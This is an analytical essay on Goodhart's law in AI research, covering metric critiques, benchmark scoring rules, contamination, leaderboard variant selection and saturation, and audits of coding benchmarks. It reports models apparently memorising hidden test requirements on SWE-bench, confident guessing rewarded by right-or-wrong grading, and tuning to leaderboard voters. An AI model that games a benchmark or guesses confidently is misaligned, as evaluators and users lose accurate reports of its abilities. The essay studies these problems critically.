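# Goodhart's law and metrics in AI research practice

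## Thomas and Uminsky's case that reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI

Goodhart's law is usually given in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary targets in 1975. In the wording that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Strathern was writing about the auditing of universities. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains that researchers whose livelihood depends on counts of publications and citations change how they work, and their managers change what they accept as quality. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell probably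 noticed the effect before Goodhart.

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something that matters but is hard or impossible to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. The test set is the set of examples on which developers score a model, and they are supposed to keep it separate from the examples they trained the model on. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on a benchmark.

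David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018:

- Regressional: proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone misses many of the best.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leaves the range in which proxy and goal went together, as with very tall people, who tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones.
- Causal: the proxy does not bring about the goal, so a teacher who starts grading students on how many questions they ask gets more questions and no more learning.
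- Adversarial: people with aims of their own manipulate the proxy.

### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, so guessing scores better than leaving a blank. This would be true even with a 3% chance. If the test instead deducts one point for a wrong answer, the same 30% guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and leaving a blank scores better.

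This arithmetic is central to an explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce with apparent confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who tune their models for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

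They propose generalising the one-point penalty by stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives the one-point penalty in the example, and 0.9 gives a nine-point penalty.

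Scoring rules are only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation for hallucinations, which they say originate in pretraining, when a model learns the statistics of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model will get many of them wrong even if the text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. Goodhart's law applies later, as a reason why further training leaves so many of these errors in place. They support that claim with an argument from incentives and a survey of benchmarks, which is suggestive but weaker evidence than an experiment that trained the same model under two scoring rules.

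Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, soon built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with the one-point penalty. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and its instructions state that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but hallucinated far less, and ranked first with a net score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

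Even with the penalty, a model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth, ahead of most of the field. A developer who cared only about the ranking could have exploited this, though no real model came close to abstaining on every question (the lowest attempt rate was 42%).

By autumn 2026 the scores had risen a great deal, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies roughly 59% right and 5% wrong.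 Which of these two models is better therefore depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points with no penalty, Carbon leads by eight with a penalty of one point per error, and they tie when the penalty is a little over half a point.

There is also some evidence here that a measure can remain reliable after it becomes a target. Part of the question set is public, so developers could have trained on it. Yet across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlate at 0.991, and the models do no better on the public ones on average. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still bases its favourable verdict on the factual knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on accuracy. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of what a model has stored, but guessing can raise it and never lower it.

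### The argument and its four principles

Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, had raised a much broader version of the worry several years earlier. In her blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, Thomas (2019) collected cases in which pursuing a number had done harm and argued that AI makes such harm more likely. She and the mathematician David Uminsky expanded the post into a paper. They released it as a preprint in 2020, and the journal *Patterns* published it in 2022 as *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*.

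The claim that the challenge is "fundamental" rests on how machines learn. In deep learning, a developer chooses a loss function, a formula that turns the model's errors on the training examples into a single number. Training then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make that number smaller. A hospital may record waiting times for years before anyone rewards its managers for shortening them, but in deep learning the measure is by definition the target from the start. If measures become less reliable when they become targets, a technology that works by optimising measures should be especially exposed to this problem, and increasingly so as its optimisation becomes more efficient.

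Thomas and Uminsky organise their cases under four principles, one of which is that most metrics are only proxies. In one case, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked in 2017 for the entries in medical records that best predict a later stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. The data recorded strokes as billing codes, which patients get only if they can reach a doctor, choose to go, and receive the right tests. As a result, the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

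Another principle is that people will game a metric, especially a powerful one. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff there, and some kept patients queuing in ambulances outside. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 69%. The post also describes how automatic essay graders, which rely on features such as sentence length and vocabulary, gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish. They also gave essays by students from mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorised chunks of text.

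Relying on metrics also encourages short-term thinking, because quarterly sales are easier to measure than customers' trust. The American bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, as a sign of lasting relationships and put its employees under intense pressure to increase it. The employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent.

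The last principle concerns where the data come from. Companies infer what people want from what they click, often on sites designed to encourage those clicks. In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, interface designs that push or trick users into decisions they might not otherwise make, and found 1,818 instances. A purchase made under a fake countdown clock, for example, is poor evidence of preference. Thomas and Uminsky have the same doubt about YouTube's use of watch time as a sign of satisfaction.

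### Three remedies

Despite these problems, Thomas and Uminsky do not reject measurement. The blog post says, "I am not opposed to metrics," and the paper recommends three ways to avoid relying on them too heavily.

The first is to use several metrics instead of one. The share of a technology company's new employees who come from under-represented groups is not very informative if most of them soon leave, so an assessment should also cover promotion, retention, ownership and pay grade.

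Thomas and Uminsky also say that metrics should be combined with qualitative accounts. They borrow an argument from Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at *The New York Times*, that a company cannot foresee everything its users will experience. It therefore cannot know in advance which metrics would capture those experiences, and has to ask users about them. Thomas and Uminsky treat model cards and datasheets as qualitative accounts too. In these documents, developers describe what a model or dataset is for, and where it may fail, in more detail than a performance figure allows.

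The remaining remedy is to involve domain experts and the people a metric will affect, preferably while its designers are still choosing it. Thomas remarks that most teachers could have foreseen what would happen when American schools began to judge them mainly by their students' test scores. In several states, teachers and principals altered the scores, and honest teachers who later taught the same students risked dismissal when results fell back to normal. The paper also cites the writer Tom Slee, who argues that an algorithm people have reason to game stays accurate only if outside rules limit what they may do, and that the algorithm's owner may profit from the wrong rules.

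Manheim's blunter suggestions are to keep the metric secret, randomise it, or choose it after the fact. A tenure candidate who does not know which figures the committee will use has less opportunity to distort them. These methods are less fair and transparent, and they are in tension with the idea of involving the people affected. Still, AA-Omniscience uses a form of secrecy by keeping some questions private, and without them, nobody could check whether the public ones still work.

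### How far the argument carries

The weakest part of Thomas and Uminsky's case is its use of the word "metric". They use it for both a training loss and a business indicator, and they also bring in its mathematical sense, a distance between two points. The mathematical sense adds very little, because whether a metric is a distance in this sense has no bearing on social harm. A distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and common training losses do not. For example, the squared error between 0 and 1 is 1, as is the squared error between 1 and 2, but the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4.

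A more important problem is the paper's shift from training losses to business indicators. Developers expect the training loss to overstate how well a model performs, which is why they hold back a test set. The people behind Wells Fargo's sales count understood the rule and had jobs to protect, whereas model parameters have no such motives. The claim that the measure is the target "by definition" holds for the loss, but most of the damage the paper describes comes from indicators that people pursued. The bank fraud and the ambulance queues required no learning algorithm. The stroke study used one, but its billing codes were a poor stand-in for strokes before any optimisation, so it illustrates a badly chosen proxy better than it illustrates Goodhart's law.

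There is a case for the wider usage. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats the output of an AI's objective function and the indicators over which people compete as the same kind of thing, with competitive pressure in the role of optimisation pressure. The analogy seems right as far as it goes, since both involve reducing something complicated to a number and then selecting on it, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect.

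*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines when optimising a metric does harm, using a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and both normally distributed, the expected value of the goal rises in fixed proportion to the measure. With equal spread, each extra point on the measure brings half a point of the goal on average. High scores overstate the goal, but a higher score still predicts a better result, so the paper calls this a very weak Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. The correlation between measure and goal then turns negative among the top values of the measure, and picking the highest scorer becomes a bad way to choose. Whether optimising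 a metric is mildly wasteful or actively harmful thus depends on the tail of the discrepancy, which Thomas and Uminsky do not estimate for their cases.

Thomas and Uminsky selected cases of failure, many of them already notorious, and did not count the metrics that people targeted with good results. Manheim, who takes the problem seriously, credits measurement with improvements in business, medicine, education and academia. Even the English waiting times are ambiguous. The gap between 90% and 69% is good evidence that the official count overstated performance, but it doesn't show whether patients waited less than they had before the target existed. If they did, the target was both gamed and useful. The cases establish that metrics can fail badly in many settings, but not how often they do. Thomas and Uminsky also support their remedies with examples and existing proposals, rather than by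 comparing organisations that adopted them with organisations that did not.

Sooner or later, somebody wants to reduce a slate of metrics to one number. Training requires this, because a developer can put several concerns into a cost function only by weighting them and adding them up. The metrics are therefore combined into one number in training, where the measure is the target by definition. Evaluation allows more freedom, but a leaderboard still has to rank the models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who otherwise defends benchmark rankings, points out that when a ranking combines many tasks, irrelevant changes can reorder the models at the top. In an invented example, a leaderboard sorts models by their average rank on five tasks, and model A leads model B because it beats B on three of them. If someone then submits a mediocre model C that comes last on those three tasks but finishes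 between B and A on the other two, B takes the lead, even though neither A's nor B's performance has changed.

| Tasks | Ranks before C enters | Ranks after C enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 2, C 3 |
| 4 and 5 | B 1, A 2 | B 1, C 2, A 3 |
| Average rank | A 1.4, B 1.6 | B 1.6, A 1.8, C 2.6 |

B now leads, even though neither A nor B has changed and C wins nothing and finishes last. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this particular reversal, but the result would then depend on the scale of each task, because a task with scores from 20 to 90 would count for far more than one with scores from 85 to 90.

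A combined score can also hide a conflict of values. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* gives the example of software that writes captions for images. Some blind users want captions to include a person's apparent gender, while transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing it. If a leaderboard averaged a score for accurate gender inference with a score for making no such inference, neither group could learn what it needs to know from the result.

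Thomas warned readers who assemble a slate of metrics to "resist the temptation to try to boil these down to a single score". The industry has mostly done so anyway. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combined ten evaluations in late 2025 and nine a year later. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on the index. Figures released five days earlier by Artificial Analysis (2026) show GPT-6 Astra seven percentage points ahead on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, while Fable 5.1 does better on other tests. When two models are tied, the choice of tests and their weights is enough to determine which ranks first. For AA-Omniscience, the company reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score separately, and a different model leads on each: Fable 5.1 on accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon on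 hallucination rate, with the lowest at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon on net score.

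## How benchmark scores rise without the ability they stand for

The way a leaderboard combines its tests can determine which model ranks first, but the scores themselves may already be misleading. Developers check their results on a benchmark, change their models and test again, and some of the resulting improvement may not extend beyond the benchmark.

### Reusing a test set

Suppose a researcher trains a hundred equally good versions of an image classifier and publishes the one that scores highest on the test set. That version was lucky with those particular images and will probably do worse on new ones, even though it never trained on the test images. Adaptive overfitting is a rise in test scores that comes from repeatedly choosing models by their results on the same test set and does not carry over to new examples. A whole field can overfit this way if each researcher builds on whichever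 published method scored highest.

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took new images from the same sources and gave the labellers the same instructions. They then ran models from the past decade on the old and new sets.

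They split the difference between a model's two results into three parts. Let L(S) be the model's error rate on the old test set and L(S′) its error rate on the new one. Let L(D) and L(D′) be the error rates it would have on an endless supply of images of the old and new kinds. Then:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

- The adaptivity gap, L(D) − L(S), is the amount by which the old test set understates the model's error because researchers tuned the model on that set.
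- The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), is the extra error that arises because the new images are of a slightly different, and perhaps harder, kind.
- The generalization gap, L(S′) − L(D′), is the luck of the draw in picking the new images.

On new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet, or about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. Sampling error explains very little of this, because the 95% margin of error with 10,000 new ImageNet images is at most one point. For a single model, nobody can separate the drop caused by tuning on the original test set (the adaptivity gap) from the drop caused by differences between the old and new images (the distribution gap). Comparing models helps if we assume that later models were tuned more on the original test set, and so should have larger adaptivity gaps.

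On new test images, the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and that of cudaconvnet, an older neural network, fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The better model's lead grew from 9.9 points to 18. If that lead had come from quirks of the old test images, it should have shrunk on the new ones.

The other models followed the same pattern. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models barely changed. The top model on ImageNet dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed in 64th place.

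The best CIFAR-10 model's lead over cudaconvnet grew partly because it was measured in percentage points. On the new images, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cudaconvnet's almost doubled. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), a forerunner of the larger study, also found that better models tended to lose more in relative terms. Still, cudaconvnet made five times as many errors as the best model on the new images, and a lead that came only from overfitting would have disappeared by either measure.

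The earlier paper also sketches an explanation in which a test set mixes easy and hard images. Suppose every model gets the easy images right, and hard images make up 20% of the old set and 34% of the new one. A technique that raises accuracy on hard images by 10 points then adds 2 points on the old set and 3.4 on the new, or 1.7 times as much. The ImageNet results fit this explanation, since Recht and colleagues reproduced the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

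Researchers may still have overfitted every model by the same amount, which a comparison between models would not reveal. Even then, the order of the models would be right, and Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that rankings replicate where absolute scores do not. Someone reading the ImageNet results in 2018 would have been badly wrong about how often the best model failed on new pictures, but mostly right about which models were better.

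### Practising for the test

That evidence comes from a period when competitors mostly trained on the images supplied with the benchmark, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training text, much of it from the web, and often do not disclose what it contains. A higher score may mean only that one model was trained on more text resembling the test.

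Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, is the crudest way a score can rise without the ability it stands for. A contaminated model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. A developer can also train a model on thousands of other questions in the same style, much as a student works through past papers. This is legitimate and may teach the model something useful. But it also teaches the model the test's conventions, such as the format of an answer, so an equally capable model with less practice will score lower.

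Private questions work well for detecting contamination but not for detecting practice on similar questions, which would have raised scores on both the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience. The close agreement between scores on the two parts therefore does not rule out such practice.

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt proposed a correction called train-before-test. It is hard to find out how much practice each model has had, so the evaluator gives them all the same practice material before testing them. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that this removed apparent gaps between newer and older models. In follow-up work, Guanhua Zhang and colleagues found that it also made rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely. Tests of related abilities ought to rank models similarly, so the closer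 agreement suggests that uneven practice had been distorting the original rankings.

The method needs suitable practice material, which many benchmarks lack. For example, the material for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, is largely reading comprehension. Results also depend heavily on which material is used. When Wang and Heckel trained a small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points.

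Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then attempts the benchmark's questions repeatedly without seeing the correct answers, and is rewarded when an answer matches the one it gives most often. Models that practised on half of the benchmark's questions did almost as well on the other half, so the improvement was mostly not specific to the questions they had practised on.

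Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company Alibaba, and to various models that developers had made by training it further. By published scores, the further training had added an average of 27 percentage points. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost vanished, and the original beat several of the models made from it. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger model and kept its lead.

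The 27 points may be an overestimate, because the published scores come from different papers, whose test conditions may have differed. The original model may also have caught up because the practice made it better at mathematics. The design of the reward makes this somewhat less likely. Apart from one question, the model has no outside source of correct answers, so it can mainly become more consistent in giving answers it already tended to give. Wang and Heckel's conclusion that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity seems plausible for these models, which are small by current standards.

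Unfamiliarity with a task can also hide a model's ability. On a benchmark of clinical cases that require a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results, general models did poorly when tested directly. After practice, they were about as accurate as human doctors.

The direct score is more useful for choosing a model to use without further training, because familiarity with a task is an advantage when the user needs that task done. The score after equal practice is better for judging whether a new training method improves reasoning. Outsiders can apply the correction only to models they can train themselves, which excludes many of the strongest commercial ones.

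### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, scores models by users' votes rather than a fixed list of questions. Users submit a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and pick the response they like better, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. He adds that the scores influence billions of dollars of investment.

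The organisers convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. It assigns each competitor a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The score is 1,000 plus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. A 100-point lead thus corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to about 51%.

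Because the number of votes is limited, every score includes some random error. Suppose a developer enters two identical models, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard error of 10 points. One will score higher by chance, and on average that score will be about 6 points above the models' true value. The excess grows with the number of entries, because each one is another chance at a high score. It averages about 15 points for the best of ten identical models and about 20 for the best of 27.

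*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, found that some companies tested several private variants on the Arena and published only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released a model that took second place. They identified the variants by asking the anonymous models who had trained them, so the count is approximate.

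*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck affects scores on LMArena's leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. The margins of error were around 21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is roughly 11, and a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise, which in this case placed one copy above four models that outranked the other.

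The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The paper's preprint used an approximate formula that gives about 18 points for the same case, but the formula overstates the expected maximum. An exact calculation with the preprint's standard error gives about 14 points, which is fairly close to LMArena's estimate.

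Simulations in which the variants differed in quality produced much larger gains. In one passage, the preprint reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, a gain of about 50 from testing twenty. The first figure would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only 27. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and this discrepancy supports the complaint. The simulations show how selection works, but they are poor evidence of how much any company gained.

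When variants do differ, only part of the winner's advantage is luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error is still 10. On average, the winner's measured score will be about 45 points above the mean, of which 36 are a real difference and 9 are luck. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. It is fairly mild, since the developer has picked a better model but overestimates how much better it is.

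As LMArena pointed out, fresh votes remove the luck from a score, though only gradually. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If the organisers pool those votes with 3,000 from before the release, an 11-point gain from luck shrinks to 6.6 points. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the gain completely.

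The other 36 points would remain however many new votes were collected, because they reflect what voters like. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since the Arena "helps providers identify their best models". It is a benefit if the voters' preferences are a good guide to what other users need. If they are not, a developer can still raise a model's score by tuning the model to the voters' taste, and new votes will not reverse the gain.

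In April 2025, LMArena said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also promised to add the publicly released version. The customised model's score may well have reflected what voters preferred, but it was misleading because people could reasonably assume it described the model they could download.

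*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested whether Arena data helps a developer tune a model. The researchers trained three versions of a small model on the same number of examples, of which none, 30% or 70% came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

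LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI model, so the result is not evidence about human votes on the Arena. The abstract of the conference version now specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena prompts improves performance on similar prompts, but it does not show how many points a company could gain on the leaderboard. A flat MMLU score also does not show that the training was useless, since people may want a model that converses better even if its factual knowledge has not improved.

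The leaderboard, now named Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new weighting scheme in July 2025 widened the confidence intervals and so produced more ties. In September 2025 the organisers began to mark the score of any model they had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it had received enough fresh votes after its release. This rule covers more models than the original promise, which applied only above ten variants, but it is less specific about the number of votes required, which the original promise set at 2,000.

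Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants and see the results privately. A developer who wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4 but does not prevent developers from tuning models to voters' taste. Arena also shares conversation data with developers of unreleased models to help them improve. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. This growing business gives Arena a reason to keep its rankings credible, and possibly also a reason to keep its customers happy.

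In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, based partly on recorded behaviour rather than votes alone. One of its measures, "steerability", originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. When Arena changed the formula in September, it acknowledged that the original gave error-prone models more opportunities to score and gave no credit to a model that needed no correction. A developer training an agent to raise that score would have had no reason to prevent the mistakes.

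## How benchmarks stop telling models apart, and what replaces them

Even accurate scores give little help in choosing between models when the leading ones all score about the same. A benchmark is saturated when its top models score near its observed ceiling and evaluators can no longer tell them apart statistically. This can happen because the models have mastered the task and there is little left to measure. Saturation is a failure of measurement only when the models still differ in ability but the test has too few questions, or too many faulty ones, to show the difference.

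Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probably rose both because models knew more and because they had trained on some of the answers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. Most of that rise is hard to explain unless the newer models know far more. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that knew everything would score around 93%, and one that scored 97% would probably have trained on the faulty answer key.

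### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, devised a measure of saturation and applied it to 60 language benchmarks. They take the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, as fractions and estimate the standard error of the gap between them:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Here m is the effective number of questions. R is the gap divided by its standard error, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). Equal scores give an index of 1, and a gap of two standard errors gives about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

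The awkward part is m. Some benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands. To keep the size of the test from dominating the index, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. This matters a great deal if the first model scores 95% on that test and the fifth scores 93%:

| Questions counted (m) | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
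|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 (square root of 500) | 7.1 points | 0.28 | 0.92 | Very high |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 1.33 | 0.17 | Low |

Under ordinary sampling theory, all 500 questions would count unless many were near-duplicates. But "low" is a generous label for the result, since two models differ significantly at the usual 95% level only if R exceeds 1.96.

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question instead, only 11 benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

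A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores. The effect of age is modest. Akhtar and colleagues rated 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the raw trend was not statistically significant. They suggest that developers' repeated optimisation against a fixed test brings the top scores closer together. But older tests were written to challenge weaker models, so ordinary progress would produce the same trend even without a Goodhart effect.

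Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test sets private. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so only a very large benefit would have shown up. The result is still plausible, because secrecy does not stop a model from mastering the task. Open-ended answers did not protect benchmarks from saturation either. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers treat this finding as tentative.

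The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a benchmark that the top models have mastered from one that no longer tells them apart. On LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace questions to limit contamination, the top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. The index was 0.99, even though the models had missed about a fifth of the available points. Akhtar and colleagues call such a tie stagnation, and better models may break it.

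Publishing margins of error would help readers recognise a tie between models without a special index, but few researchers do this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Two coding benchmarks and their audits

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the code from before a human fixed it, then writes its own fix. The evaluator runs tests the model has not seen. Brand and Denain (2025) noted in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. They thought saturation would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own.

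OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking engineers to review 1,699 older tasks and remove the flawed ones. In February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, the company stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Often the tests checked for details that the task description left out. For example, the tests for one task imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

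The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the real ceiling would be about 84%, three points above the best score. Faulty grading would then explain much of the plateau. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, which would leave more room for improvement.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three reproduced the human fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash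 did so from a prompt containing only a task's ID.

Those 31 tasks amount to 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the gain of the previous six months. This doesn't prove that exposure caused the gain, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. OpenAI published examples of memorised answers but didn't estimate how many points they accounted for. The evidence supports the claim that nobody could tell what a gain of a few points near the top meant, but not OpenAI's stronger conclusion that improvements no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development.

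Scores have since gone well past the supposed ceiling. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, a short unsigned summary, gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as 93.9%. If 82 tasks are flawed, the model must have passed at least 50 of them. It may have memorized the hidden requirements or inferred them from a project's conventions, or the auditors may have underestimated what a strong model could work out.

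OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and its problems are longer and more realistic. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

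The faults in SWE-bench Pro pushed scores in both directions. Some tests failed correct solutions, as before, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged lax testing to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken is therefore not enough to tell whether the 80.3% score is too high or too low.

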